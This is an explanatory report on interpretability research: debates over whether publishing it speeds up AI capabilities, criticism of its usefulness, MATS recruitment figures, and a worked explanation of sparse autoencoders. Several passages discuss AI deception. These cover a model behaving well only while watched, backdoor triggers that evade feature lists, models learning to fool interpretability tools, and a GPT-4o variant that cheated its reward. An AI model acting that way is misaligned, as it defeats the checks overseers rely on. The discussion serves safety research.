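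The physicist SueYeon Chung presents her work as AI safety research, but her grant comes from a general university fellowship rather than a safety funder. Harvard Gazette's *Aramont Fellowships give scientists freedom to concentrate on high-risk, high-reward research* (2026) lists her among ten winners, whose other projects include research on dogs' brains and wastewater. Her project, "The Physics of Intelligence: Linking Neural Representations and AI Safety and Alignment", draws on an old problem in computational neuroscience, how intelligent behaviour arises from patterns of neural activity. The title doesn't show why she frames the work this way. She may think AI safety is the best use of her methods, or the words may now appeal to any selection committee.

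## The dispute over whether publishing interpretability speeds up AI, 2022 to 2024

The people who funded and taught interpretability assumed that more of it would make AI safer. Some safety researchers worried that it would instead help companies build more capable AI sooner, leaving less time to solve alignment. The worry was mostly theoretical until December 2022, when a group at Stanford published a language-model design that drew on Anthropic's work on induction heads, the attention heads that continue a pattern from earlier in a text. If the worry is justified, the value of an interpretability researcher's work (v in the earlier arithmetic) is lower than it looks.

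### The argument for worrying

The argument that publishing speeds up AI assumes that understanding a machine shows people how to improve it. Hobbhahn and Chan (2023), in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, compare this to biology, where better understanding led to better medicine. They see three ways interpretability could speed up AI. An attempt to make a network more interpretable might also make it more capable, though they knew of no case. Interpretability might give capability researchers an idea, as it did at Stanford. It might also speed up ordinary development, because a team that can see whether a model has learned a concept needs fewer experiments to teach it that concept.

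The next premise is that developers will use such insights for capability first, because they can quickly measure whether a change lowers a model's prediction error but have no comparable score for alignment. Hobbhahn and Chan add that most people who read a machine-learning conference paper care more about capability than alignment.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an alignment nonprofit, supported interpretability. In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023), he guessed that the field was not yet close to insights that would significantly improve capabilities. But if it was on track to matter for safety, he expected it to stumble on serious capability improvements first. In the comments, Peter Barnett said he had doubted that interpretability would help capability researchers, since most advances seemed to come from scaling up models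 and tinkering with their design. He had since heard the argument that tinkering gets more expensive as models grow, which might lead researchers to look to interpretability for ideas.

The last premise is that the recruits themselves may speed up AI. A student who can work out how a transformer operates internally has much of the skill needed to build a better one, and may take that skill to a company trying to do so.

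### What two new architectures took from interpretability

The Stanford design, called H3, was meant to replace attention with a method that needs less computation. An attention head compares each token with every earlier one, so a text four times as long takes about sixteen times the work. A state space model instead keeps a running summary and updates it at each token. In H3 the work grows roughly as N log N, where N is the length of the text, so going from 2,048 tokens to 8,192 multiplies it by about 4.7. But existing state space models predicted text less well than transformers.

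Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, looked for the reason with two tiny artificial tasks. In the induction task, a model reads 30 tokens and must recall which one followed a special marker earlier in the sequence. In the recall task, it reads pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1", then sees "a" again and must answer "2". They chose these tasks because Olsson and colleagues had argued that the ability to solve them, or variants of them, accounts for most of a transformer's in-context learning. Two-layer models got these percentages right:

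| Task | Guessing | S4D (older design) | Gated State Spaces (older design) | H3 | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | 5.0 | 35.6 | 6.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Recall | 25.0 | 86.0 | 78.0 | 99.8 | 100.0 |

Fu and colleagues concluded that the older designs could not remember what came after a particular event or compare tokens across the text, so they built H3 to do both. To link "a" with 3, one component of H3 passes the previous token to each position. If that token was "a", a multiplication lets the current token, 3, into a long-term memory. A second multiplication releases the 3 only when the current token is "a". The component that passes along the previous token does the same job as the earlier of the two heads in an induction circuit.

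Interpretability research therefore gave Fu and colleagues the diagnosis and a model to copy, but they took the multiplications from linear attention, an earlier substitute for attention that needs less compute, and the long-term memory from older state space models. They also cite a different source for the recall task, so they might have found at least part of the weakness without Anthropic's paper.

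Their results on ordinary text make the debt look even smaller. The results are measured in perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely next tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. All the models had about 125 million weights.

| Design | On its own | With two attention layers added |
|---|---|---|
| Gated State Spaces | 24.0 | 19.8 |
| H3 | 21.0 | 19.6 |
| Transformer | 20.6 | not applicable |

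On its own, H3 beat the older design by 3 points but still lost to the transformer. A hybrid of H3 and two ordinary attention layers beat the transformer, but the older design did almost as well with the same two layers. The lesson from induction heads therefore mattered a good deal for replacing attention altogether but very little for the hybrid, which Fu and colleagues scaled up to 2.7 billion weights.

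A follow-up design, Hyena, generalised H3. In *Hyena Hierarchy*, Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023) again used induction and recall tasks, which they describe as grounded in mechanistic interpretability, to identify the properties of attention worth keeping. They wanted a layer whose calculation depends on the input, whose number of weights does not grow in step with the length of the text, and which lets any two positions interact, however far apart. With 335 million weights, Hyena matched a transformer's perplexity on a standard collection of text using 20% less computation in training. On texts of 64,000 tokens, it ran 100 times faster than a highly optimised version of attention.

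In its acknowledgments, the Hyena paper credits research by Olsson and by Nanda on the inner workings of transformers, among other things, with making the work possible. Nanda had written that he would be "pretty surprised" if his study of grokking proved directly useful for capabilities. Thanking researchers for inspiration does not prove direct use, but it shows how hard it is to guess which findings will interest capability researchers.

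Daniel Fu, Tri Dao and Christopher Ré worked on both papers, so the two belong to one line of research and are not independent cases. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* (2023), a forum post about them, predicted that neither would bring advanced AI much closer. Chan went further in the comments, writing that researchers had credited interpretability for new designs before, but that as far as he knew no real capability advance had come of it, and certainly none that had lasted as models grew. He also thought that because so few capability ideas last, the record is weak evidence about the next one, which could have a very large effect. He wrote this nine months after H3 appeared, which is early to judge whether a design will last.

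### Stopping early, and a later case

The other case that critics cited was early-exit inference, which makes a model run faster by saving computation. It uses a method similar to the logit lens, in which a researcher takes the activations after a middle layer and applies the step that normally turns the last layer's output into probabilities. This shows what the model would predict if it stopped there. In early-exit inference, if the model is already confident after a middle layer, the system outputs the token and skips the remaining layers.

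In a hypothetical 48-layer model where 60% of tokens can leave after layer 12, the average token passes through 0.6 × 12 + 0.4 × 48 = 26.4 layers, 45% fewer than the full 48.

A critic of interpretability argued in 2023 that the concrete application of the logit lens was early exit, which saves computation by skipping a model's later layers, rather than the hoped-for system to catch deception. But he noted that the early-exit paper he had in mind does not cite the logit lens. Engineers who want to save computation have their own reasons to look at middle layers, so the paper is poor evidence that publishing the logit lens did any harm, and some evidence that engineers would have developed early exit without it.

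Christopher Potts of Stanford gives a later and broader example in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*. He writes that sustained study of attention, including attention sinks (tokens that draw heavy attention weight despite carrying little meaning) and unusually large activation values, has led to "numerous fundamental improvements". He admits that much of this work, unlike most interpretability research, was free-form analysis mixed with intuition and trial and error, so its results provide little evidence about whether reverse-engineering circuits makes models more capable.

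Potts cites the improvements in reply to people who think interpretability is useless, and he wants more methods with a clear path from analysis to improvement. In 2023 Nanda had said he would be sad to see a field where pushing hard to make models better was high-status. Both want interpretability to be useful, but they would reward different kinds of papers.

### To publish or not

Hobbhahn and Chan wrote their post partly because safety researchers on Twitter were worried about H3. They thought publishing was good by default because it lets strangers build on the work, gives authors feedback, and helps unknown newcomers get noticed. They also saw it as a way to build the field, since interpretability papers fit academic conferences better than most safety research does, and outsiders might see them there.

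They recommended "differential publishing", in which a researcher with a fundamental insight about how networks work would first show it to a few trusted people, while a paper reporting one more circuit could go anywhere because it carries very little risk. The alignment forums are an option between a private document and a conference paper, since more of their readers care about safety. They advised caution because nobody can take back a published idea, and because a handful of decisions probably account for most of the good or harm. They thought beginners should not worry much, since a first project without a mentor is very unlikely to be dangerous.

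Others wanted researchers to publish much less. Soares advised them to keep their work private once it could significantly advance capabilities, and to share it within a network of people across organisations who had promised not to use it that way. In the comments on Hobbhahn and Chan's post, James Payor thought that too much was already public, including Anthropic's work on transformer circuits, which he admired and was glad to have read. He objected especially to publishing for prestige. He called seeking it from capability researchers "drinking from a poisoned well", because they would give most of it to the work that helped them most.

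Hobbhahn and Chan asked Stephen Casper for his opinion, and he said that if work is too risky to publish, it may often be better not to do it. He also pointed out that many methods that make a network more interpretable also make it perform worse, which is a reason to publish them.

The field mostly kept publishing. TransformerLens, the problem lists and the hackathon reports were all public, and the large grant programmes of 2025 and 2026 invited universities to apply. Some researchers may have held results back, but outsiders cannot count that work. Even Soares thought secrecy was much more urgent for open capability research than for interpretability.

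### Replies to the worry

One commenter on Hobbhahn and Chan's post thought publishing must help safety more in relative terms, because so few people worked on interpretability and so many on capabilities. Starting from the same imbalance, a commenter on the Hungry Hippos case study thought any insight would mostly help people working on capabilities, because there were more of them and their problem was easier.

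Who is right depends on how a paper helps its readers. Suppose 100 people work on safety and 10,000 on capabilities (these numbers are also invented). If a paper saves each side five years of one person's work, safety gains 5% of a year's effort and capabilities gain 0.05%. If the paper instead makes everybody 1% more productive, capabilities gain the equivalent of 100 people and safety gains one, but both sides move 1% faster, so whichever would have finished first still does. Publishing can change the order for the worse only if it speeds up capabilities by a larger percentage than safety. Capability is easy to measure, which is a reason to expect this, but two papers from one laboratory are weak evidence that it happens.

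Rohin Shah, who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, replied to the 2023 critique. The critic had said that interpretability can also advance capabilities, and that training a model against an interpretability tool partly teaches it to fool the tool. Shah answered that both objections seem to apply to any technique for building aligned models, so he could not see which other work on building such models the critic would prefer. If the critic really wanted a very long pause in AI progress, Shah wrote, he should have argued against alignment research in general.

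This is a good answer to someone who wants researchers to leave interpretability for another method of aligning models. It does not refute the worry, because someone who favours a pause can accept that the worry applies to nearly all alignment research. Lucius Bushnaq, another researcher whom Hobbhahn and Chan consulted, thought that aligning a system required much the same understanding as improving one. On that view, interpretability was safe in 2023 mainly because it did not yet work, and researchers should set up confidentiality rules before it did.

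Secrecy can also hinder recruitment. Nanda thought that significant barriers to publishing would be toxic to a thriving academic field, and that such a field was worth having even if it helped capabilities somewhat. Soares conceded that keeping research private would slow the field's growth. An academic at the University of Melbourne argued that the students and professors who could do interpretability would publish something anyway, so it was better that they publish interpretability work. He expected colleagues to join because the work was interesting or high-status, and to drift towards the parts that also served capabilities, but he still counted that as progress. He added that successful recruitment would weaken the forums' influence over what people publish. This could make it harder to recruit widely first and agree on restraint later.

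The pseudonymous commenter 1a3orn made a different case against secrecy. He argued that a small closed group could keep the solution to interpretability to itself if it were one big insight, but that if the solution is good software, it needs thousands of users to complain about it and fix it. He would accept AI arriving six months sooner if everybody got tools to look inside their models.

### Admitting people who do not worry about catastrophe

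In 2023 the organisers of MATS said they wanted to admit only scholars whose basic motive was reducing catastrophic risk. Access to mentors from the leading AI companies might attract people with other motives, and training them could speed up their contributions to capabilities. They might also take places from people who cared about the risk. The organisers were advertising the summer 2023 round more widely, including on Rob Miles's YouTube and TikTok channels, but had no plans to relax this criterion.

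One reader thought the caution pointless because everyone already knew that AI was the place to go for money or status. The organisers agreed that they were unlikely to be adding to the excitement about AI, but kept the policy. They also estimated that one additional typical MATS scholar working on safety was worth 5 to 10 additional typical capability researchers, partly because most capability researchers did work that hardly mattered, such as generating images.

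Taken literally, this estimate implies that if every scholar would otherwise have stayed out of AI, the programme would break even with 83% of them going into capabilities at the lower figure, or 91% at the higher one. But the estimate uses a typical capability researcher for comparison. Someone who has spent months with a mentor from a leading company may be much more likely to work on its most advanced models, and may do more there than the average employee.

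The policy also limits MATS as a recruitment route, because selecting applicants for concern about the risk will tend to turn away physicists who are interested only in the puzzle.

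## The 2023 argument that interpretability drew too many newcomers

The MATS organisers tried to keep out people who did not care about catastrophic risk. In August 2023 Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who taught courses and bootcamps on AI safety, argued that too many of the people who cared about this risk went into interpretability, and that most would reduce it more by doing something else. He had set out to criticise a list Neel Nanda had compiled of reasons for doing interpretability research, and went on to criticise nearly every reason he could find.

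### Nineteen reasons to look inside

In *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability*, Nanda (2022) listed 19 arguments he had heard for how the research might reduce existential risk. He spent one to three hours on the list and warned that its categories overlapped. Many of the arguments concern checking a finished model before release, for misalignment in general or deception in particular. Others concern training, where researchers might notice a bad tendency early and stop. Some are scientific, such as predicting how larger models will behave, or social, such as giving regulators something definite to require. One, called microscope AI, is to study the insides of powerful systems to learn what they know, instead of deploying them. Another is that it is hard to imagine a world in which understanding these systems would not help.

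A small discussion group scored each argument out of ten. The highest-scoring argument was that interpretability would speed up other alignment research by showing why a model gives misaligned answers, and auditing for deception came second. The argument that rival developers could trust each other more if they could inspect each other's systems came last. Nanda told readers not to take these quick scores seriously.

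The group disagreed about when to use the tools. Nanda preferred to inspect a model after training, because a model gets no feedback on how its thoughts look from the inside, so even a model that is very good at lying might be easy to catch. Training a model against the tool would teach it to fool the tool. Others thought that using the tool during training could steer the model away from deception before it became good at it.

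The list does not include drawing people into alignment research. The closest item is that a real example of a feared failure might convince sceptics and so bring more people to work on the problem.

### Other ways to reach the same ends

Segerie's most general objection was that whatever someone hopes to do with interpretability, they could probably do better by other means. He also thought that one research subject could not serve so many purposes well, and that people who wanted better regulation, for example, should work on regulation. He added that the research might speed up AI development, the worry H3 had prompted.

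He pointed out that interpretability had explained surprises after other people found them, rather than predicting them. Researchers saw grokking before anyone reverse-engineered a network that showed it. OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 could not spell words, and two months later Google's Imagen could, though nobody had studied the fault by looking inside the model.

Deception mattered more, since it was the main reason people gave for doing the research. Nanda had suggested that looking at random parts of a model might be enough to find it. Segerie could not see how fully explaining the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small, or any other circuit picked at random, would help catch a lying model. He cited the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, who had sorted interpretability into eight levels of difficulty, of which only the top two would help against deception. Segerie thought the field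 had reached level 2 and already had negative results at level 4.

He borrowed another objection from Hubinger. Inspectors can find a deceptive plan only if the model has one at the time, and a dangerous model might not. A factory cleaning robot has no plan for what to do in a jungle, but it would still do something if it were put in one. Similarly, a model might cooperate because cooperating works well while people are watching, without ever having considered what it would do once they stopped.

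Segerie predicted that if DeepMind ever announced it had caught a language model deceiving people, it would probably have found the deception through ordinary prompting. He wanted more researchers to attack models with difficult inputs, deliberately build small deceptive models to study, and read the reasoning models write before they answer. He gave about a 60% chance that the first AI systems able to plan something catastrophic would have to do much of that planning in readable English. Fabien Roger, who had proposed the idea, gave it 20%.

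Hubinger replied that he had called interpretability hard but thought the alternatives were even harder. He argued that someone can study a deceptive model in the laboratory without learning how to prevent one, and that a model can deceive without writing its deception down in a form people can read. He also expected good safety tests to need interpretability, because a test of behaviour alone can miss what the model would do in other situations.

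His reply weakens Segerie's use of "better", because a method that works sooner on today's models might fail on the ones that matter most. But it doesn't show that interpretability will work on them either. In 2025 a reader of the post cited a case in which looking inside a model revealed something that behavioural testing had missed. OpenAI researchers had studied a version of GPT-4o that had learned to cheat its reward. Their main behavioural test found no misalignment, but a sparse autoencoder feature linked to a toxic persona was more active than in the ordinary model. This was a warning sign, though it fell some way short of catching a model in a lie.

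### Why a complete list would not be enough

Some researchers hoped to list every feature in a model and check the list for dangerous ones, an aim known as enumerative safety. Segerie thought this was doomed even if they could make the list. A feature that responds to guns, for example, might mean that the model is dangerous or only that it can recognise a dangerous object. He compared features to atoms, whose individual properties are little help in predicting whether the molecule they form is poisonous.

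Situational awareness, a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, is a better example of the problem. It worries safety researchers because a model needs it to tell a test from real use. But it would probably consist of harmless features, such as the date, the place and what the user currently wants. An engineer would learn little about the danger from finding these features, and removing them would make the assistant worse.

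He also doubted that anyone could make the list. Because of superposition, a feature may be spread over any combination of neurons, so checking them one at a time isn't enough. A layer of only 100 neurons has 2¹⁰⁰ possible combinations, or about 10³⁰, even ignoring how strongly each neuron takes part.

The arithmetic is right, but a search doesn't have to try every combination. Sparse autoencoders learn a set of useful directions from examples, and when Segerie later reviewed his own post, he was surprised at how well they worked. He changed his verdict on listing features from "doomed" to unsure, but still argued that a list cannot prove a model safe. If a model behaves well until it sees a secret trigger, and researchers train the autoencoder on text that never contains the trigger, their list would include no feature for the bad behaviour.

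He objected that full reverse engineering would be too powerful, because anyone who could rewrite GPT-4 as readable code would understand intelligence well enough to build something more dangerous. He thought a coarser description, showing only that the model can write code and break into computers, would be redundant, because people could learn the same thing by testing the model.

Many cases fall between those two. A partial account might show which cue sets off a behaviour, which a test would reveal only if it included that cue. Segerie made an exception for finding where a model represents its goal and changing only that, which he called promising. He was also fairly hopeful about latent adversarial training, in which developers disturb a model's activations instead of its inputs during training, and teach it to behave well anyway.

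On microscope AI, he argued that Go players had improved by watching how programs play, not by reading their weights. He later praised a 2023 study in which researchers extracted new chess ideas from AlphaZero, a program far stronger than any human, and taught them to skilled players. He still expected that future AI systems could teach such ideas directly.

### Three replies and a review

Segerie had asked DeepMind and OpenAI for a written plan of what their interpretability teams expected to achieve. Rohin Shah, answering for himself and not for Google DeepMind, saw the work mainly as a bet on giving researchers new things they could do to a model, which they or others could use to build better alignment techniques. Someone who holds this view would accept that interpretability had few uses in 2023, because the techniques it was meant to support did not exist yet. The weakness is that there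 is no obvious date by which to judge the bet a failure.

Richard Ngo, who had made the comparison with Galileo, thought interpretability was the best hope of a principled understanding of deep learning, and that this was reason enough to recommend it. He thought alignment researchers spent too much effort reasoning backwards from the outcome they wanted, and too little following whatever gave them useful feedback now. Another commenter replied that people who want a principled theory should work on theory directly and use interpretability to find where it fails. Ngo thought existing mathematical theories explained too little about the real world to be a more direct route.

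Even so, Ngo agreed with Segerie about the newcomers. He wrote that, based on the figures in the post, people were probably overweighting interpretability. These positions are compatible, because it can make sense for a hundred researchers to work on a subject even if the next one should choose something else.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, thought that mechanistic interpretability was very far from ambitious success. When researchers replace part of a network with their explanation of it, the result usually predicts worse than a much smaller network would, even though they choose the parts that are easiest to explain. The account of the curve detectors recovered about half of the performance, but he guessed that it captured well under 10% of the information, because the first improvements in a network's performance are the easiest to get. He saw a clearer use for methods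 that study a model from the top down and don't need to explain all of it.

Segerie's later review graded his own claims:

| Claim in 2023 | His later verdict |
|---|---|
| Other methods do the same job better | Basically right so far, unsure about the future |
| Detecting deception this way is out of reach | Too strong; "much simpler" without interpretability for now |
| Listing every feature is doomed | Unsure, perhaps wrong |
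| Publishing interpretability is harmful | Probably wrong |
| Too many junior researchers choose it | Still wanted a more varied field |

He could not name a mechanistic technique that beat ordinary alternatives on a realistic task outside interpretability, but he cited a start-up's claim to have steered a model better with sparse autoencoders than with other methods. He also admitted that he had undervalued understanding for its own sake. He revised his claims about the technology more than his claim about where newcomers should go.

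### Interpretability as bait

Segerie's favorite theory of impact for interpretability was outreach. He considered it an engaging introduction to AI research and used it in his own classes. It could also be used to show the public strange failures and explain that nobody knows how these systems work. Above all, it was very successful at recruiting technical people. He called it a honeypot for junior researchers, who would then probably be better off doing something else unless they had an unusual talent for it.

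This amounts to an argument in four steps:

1. Interpretability attracts people who would not otherwise have come to alignment research.
2. Most of them would reduce the risk more by working on another part of AI safety.
3. Other parts of the field have room for them.
4. They will move once they have arrived.

Whether recruiting through interpretability does any good depends on the last step, when newcomers move on to other safety work. Suppose that interpretability is half as valuable as other safety work, and that people spend ten years in the field. Someone who moves after two years has an average value of (2 × 0.5 + 8 × 1) / 10 = 0.9, while someone who never moves has 0.5. The earlier sum had 100 entrants, 40 of whom would not otherwise have entered safety work, and half of those 40 stayed. With these values, the net effect is +12 if everyone moves after two years and −20 if nobody does.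 All these numbers are invented.

#### Whom it attracted

Segerie had plenty of evidence that newcomers liked interpretability. He counted ARENA projects and hackathon entrants, and the students at his last three bootcamps had all started out interested in it. In his later review, he wrote that even a rough introduction to interpretability held students' attention better than carefully prepared sessions on AI risks, so he scheduled it early in the course.

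However, nearly all the people he counted had already signed up for something about AI safety. Their choices support the complaint that too many newcomers chose interpretability, but they don't show whether interpretability draws outsiders into the field. His evidence on that was mostly his experience as a teacher.

More usefully, *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, by Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues, reports what the programme's 63 scholars thought they would have been doing that winter without it.

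| Most likely alternative | Share of scholars |
|---|---|
| Alignment research alone, without a mentor | 24% |
| A job at a technology company, outside alignment | 21% |
| Alignment research with a mentor | 13% |
| Taking classes | 13% |

In the survey, 37% expected to be doing alignment research anyway, and 34% expected to be in an ordinary technology job or in class. The survey covers every subject and only one winter, so it can't show what share entered because of interpretability. A student in class that winter might have joined the field a year later. The results do suggest that a programme can contain many people from both groups, and that a large interpretability group at MATS is poor evidence that interpretability recruited that many people.

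#### Whether they would do more good elsewhere

This step depends on Segerie's technical case, which the replies only partly rebutted. In 2023 interpretability had little to show on realistic safety tasks. But the step also compares interpretability with other work, and Segerie argued only the interpretability side. Ngo complained that the post listed alternatives, such as benchmarks for dangerous capabilities and technical research for regulators, without showing that they were valuable. Segerie conceded this about governance and coordination, and said he hoped to write that case separately.

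Ngo thought so many people worked on interpretability mainly because they saw no alternative that looked as promising. He said the best way to change that would be to explain clearly why other subjects deserved their time. If he was right, the newcomers were choosing reasonably given what they had been shown, and a good list of problems in another subject would do more to persuade them to switch than a critique of interpretability.

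Several of Segerie's alternatives grew. In his review, he was pleased that benchmarks for dangerous capabilities had become an important field and that researchers had built the deceptive laboratory models he had wanted. The first major findings about deception in language models had also come from behavioural tests. This is reasonable evidence that an extra newcomer in 2023 could have done well outside interpretability, though Segerie was judging his own forecasts.

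#### Whether there was room

One commenter thought interpretability drew so many junior researchers because it was almost the only thing they could productively work on. That was an exaggeration, since MATS scholars were already working on evaluations. But newcomers need mentors, who were harder to find in some of the subjects where critics wanted more people.

A MATS organiser, commenting on the retrospective by Rocket and colleagues, said the programme had tried to add governance. It approached seven governance and strategy researchers for summer 2023, and one was interested. For the 2024 programmes it approached 25 and heard from seven. The organiser suggested that governance fellowships already used most of the available mentors.

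Interpretability was also short of places. Segerie worried that people worked hard on applications to its popular MATS streams, were rejected and became discouraged. Nanda admitted 30 people to the online training for winter 2023–24, and ten went on to do research with him in person. Two years later, the odds of moving from the online training to in-person research were slightly worse. *Neel Nanda MATS Applications* (2025) advertised about 32 places online and about eight in person, and required every applicant to complete a research task of 12 to 20 hours.

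Rejected applicants can still benefit from the training. Jay Bailey, who took it a year earlier and did not reach the in-person stage, said it had helped him decide whether to pursue interpretability and how best to contribute to alignment. But he said this in a testimonial for the programme, and rejected applicants who write testimonials are unlikely to be the ones who were discouraged.

#### Whether they move on, or keep solving puzzles

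Segerie said he had a background in mathematics and machine learning, wanted to recycle it, and went into interpretability "without asking too many questions". He used the term nerd sniping, which means distracting a clever person with a problem so interesting that they drop what they were doing. One commenter agreed, saying he had met smart people stuck in aimless exploration. Another saw the endless supply of puzzles as a strength, since it would teach people technical skills even if the answers were useless.

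Segerie argues that what attracts people to interpretability also keeps them on narrow questions. His own career is a counterexample, because he left interpretability and co-founded the French Center for AI Safety. But one career is weak evidence, and someone who writes a long attack on a subject is unusually likely to leave it.

MATS made it hard for scholars to ignore how their research might reduce AI risk. In winter 2023–24 each scholar had to write a research plan, which was graded out of 100, with up to 40 points for its theory of impact and 20 for the risk it addressed. The median score for theory of impact was 32. Mentors also rated how strongly scholars cared about reducing AI risk. The median rating was 8 out of 10, and 85% of scholars scored at least 6. A 5 meant that the scholar might switch subject entirely if the work became inconvenient.

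Interpretability was the largest subject in this cohort, so the scores are evidence against the view that people choose it only because they like puzzles. The evidence is weaker than it seems, because MATS selected applicants for a motive beyond enjoying puzzles and mentors were rating people they had chosen. Someone who argues well for a plan might also continue the project even if the argument fails.

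### MATS reduces the share

Interpretability accounted for 44% of scholars' research at MATS in winter 2023–24. Rocket and colleagues counted it in 52% of the final presentations, and mechanistic interpretability alone in 37%. They thought this was too much, and planned to take fewer mentors in mechanistic interpretability and more in evaluations, scalable oversight and control.

They estimated that there were about 500 technical AI safety researchers, and a MATS cohort had about 60 scholars, so the programme could unintentionally change what the whole field worked on. They also thought a mentor's value depended on who else MATS had already chosen, so the next interpretability mentor might add less than the last. Ryan Kidd, who helps to run MATS, made a similar point on *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, when he compared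 the programme to an index fund that holds many theories of change at once. Unlike Segerie's stronger claims, this argument does not assume that interpretability is a bad subject.

| Cohort | Interpretability | Evaluations | Oversight and control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2023–24 | 44% | 18% | 17% |
| Summer 2024, as planned | 35% | 17% | 27% |
| Winter 2024–25 | 23% | 22% | 31% |

Interpretability remained the largest track in the summer plan, and it was still the most popular among both 54 prospective mentors and 1,331 applicants for the two following programmes. MATS planned to give it a smaller share of the cohort than in the previous winter. But because the summer cohort grew to about 90 scholars, the planned 35% would have meant roughly 32 people in interpretability, up from 28.

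The real fall came in winter 2024–25, when 18 of 77 MATS scholars worked on interpretability. By then, MATS had asked 12 outside advisers to rate mentor applicants. Interpretability had the most applicants, 24 out of 86, but MATS accepted only seven (29%), compared with half of the applicants in the other four tracks. Five of the advisers worked on mechanistic interpretability, and Nanda was on the panel, so hostility to the subject is an unlikely explanation. However, MATS chose among the middling applicants partly to make the research more varied.

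A few mentors can change these shares greatly. Nanda's ten scholars in winter 2023–24 were more than a third of the roughly 28 in interpretability. He pointed out that counting mentors is misleading because some take one scholar and others take ten.

A commenter on the retrospective, who worked in AI policy, thought MATS was still too passive. He argued that scholars' interests depended partly on whom the programme selected, and pointed to the ERA fellowship, which planned to put two-thirds of its fellows on governance. The same objection applies to the popularity figures, because people who apply to a programme known for interpretability will tend to want to work on it. The 1,331 applications therefore don't show what technical people in general would choose.

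The new shares show how MATS divided its places among subjects, but not whether the people who would have filled the lost interpretability places took up evaluations or went to a technology company. If most took up evaluations, they were already committed to safety, and interpretability had only affected which subject they chose. If most went to a company, they had been drawn to safety by interpretability, and MATS gave up some recruits for a better mix of subjects. Later track figures are less useful for answering this question because, according to an unsigned analysis of MATS admissions, interpretability no longer had its own track by summer 2026.

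## Published results and hiring at the large AI laboratories, 2023 to 2026

While MATS was reducing interpretability's share of its places, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI were publishing the results that made the subject widely known outside AI safety. Most of these results relied on sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to separate a model's overlapping features. The companies also released free tools, ran fellowships and advertised jobs. There is stronger evidence that the results attracted attention than that they brought people into the field.

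### How a sparse autoencoder works

Researchers run a language model on a large amount of text and record the activations of one layer, a list of numbers x for each token. They then train an autoencoder to break each x into a few parts and rebuild it from them.

1. **Encode.** Multiply x by a table of learned weights W, add a learned bias b, and replace negative results with zero, so that f = ReLU(Wx + b). The list f is usually much longer than x, and each entry shows how active one feature is.
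2. **Decode.** Each feature has a direction, which is a list as long as x. Multiply each direction by its feature's activity and add the results to get x̂, the rebuilt version of x. (Real autoencoders add another bias here.)
3. **Score.** Compute the loss ||x − x̂||² + λ·Σ|f|. The first term is the squared error of the rebuilt list. The second adds up the activities and multiplies the total by λ, a number the researchers choose. Training adjusts the weights, biases and directions to make the loss small, which keeps most features at zero for any one token.

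Suppose x is (2, 0) and the autoencoder has three features. Their directions are the three arrows from the earlier example of superposition: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). If the encoder uses these directions as its weights and has no bias, it computes 2, −1 and −1, and the ReLU turns these into f = (2, 0, 0). The decoder returns 2 × (1, 0), which equals x.

Other activities would rebuild x just as well. The three arrows cancel when added in equal amounts, so activities of 3, 1 and 1 also give (2, 0). The penalty makes the autoencoder prefer the simpler description. With λ = 0.1:

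| Activities f | Rebuilt x̂ | Squared error | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 0, 0 | (2, 0) | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 3, 1, 1 | (2, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0, 0, 0 | (0, 0) | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 1.95, 0, 0 | (1.95, 0) | 0.0025 | 0.195 | 0.1975 |

The last row has the lowest loss, so the penalty also pushes the autoencoder to underestimate how active a feature is. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes two designs that avoid this. OpenAI's TopK version keeps the K largest activities and sets the rest to zero. Google DeepMind's JumpReLU version sets an activity to zero only if it falls below a learned threshold. Its penalty counts the active features instead of adding up their sizes, so reducing an active feature's value from 2 to 1.95 does not lower the penalty.

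Researchers don't specify in advance which features a sparse autoencoder should learn. They interpret each feature from the texts that activate it most, as they do with neurons. According to *Position* (2025), early researchers trained sparse autoencoders directly on images and found features such as edges.

### From one layer to a commercial model

In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues trained autoencoders on 8 billion activations recorded from a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. One of those neurons responded to a mixture of Korean text, web requests, academic citations and English dialogue. The group concentrated on an autoencoder with 4,096 features, eight for every neuron, and argued that a typical feature was interpretable. Some features responded to a single kind of text, such as Arabic script or DNA sequences.

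Anthropic's researchers had first hoped to build models without superposition, but found that single neurons could still mix unrelated features. "Towards Monosemanticity" (2023) explains why with a small calculation. Suppose a model has one neuron, which is either on or off, and must handle four equally common features, only one of which appears at a time. Each feature calls for a different next token. The model's cross-entropy loss is lower if the neuron turns on for two of the features than if it turns on for only one.

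If the neuron responds only to feature A, the model predicts the correct token with certainty when A appears and otherwise splits its prediction evenly among three tokens. Its average error is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron responds to both A and B, the model always splits its prediction evenly between two tokens, and its error is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favors the neuron that responds to both, so the group turned to separating features after training.

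Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, working outside Anthropic, had the same idea. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), they reported features that were easier to interpret than those from comparable methods, using orders of magnitude less computing power than training the original models. This was encouraging for newcomers without a laboratory behind them. Anthropic also put its features online for anyone to browse and added an appendix of advice on training autoencoders. Bricken and colleagues said they had not found a satisfactory measure of whether an autoencoder was working, which left outsiders an important problem to work on.

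In May 2024, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues published *Scaling Monosemanticity*, for which they trained three sparse autoencoders on activations from the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet, a model Anthropic was selling at the time. In all three, fewer than 300 features were active per token on average, and the reconstructed activations explained at least 65% of the variance in the originals.

Many features never activated. Templeton and colleagues called a feature dead if it did not activate on any of 10 million sample tokens.

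| Features in the autoencoder | Share dead | Features left |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | About 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | About 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | About 11.7 million |

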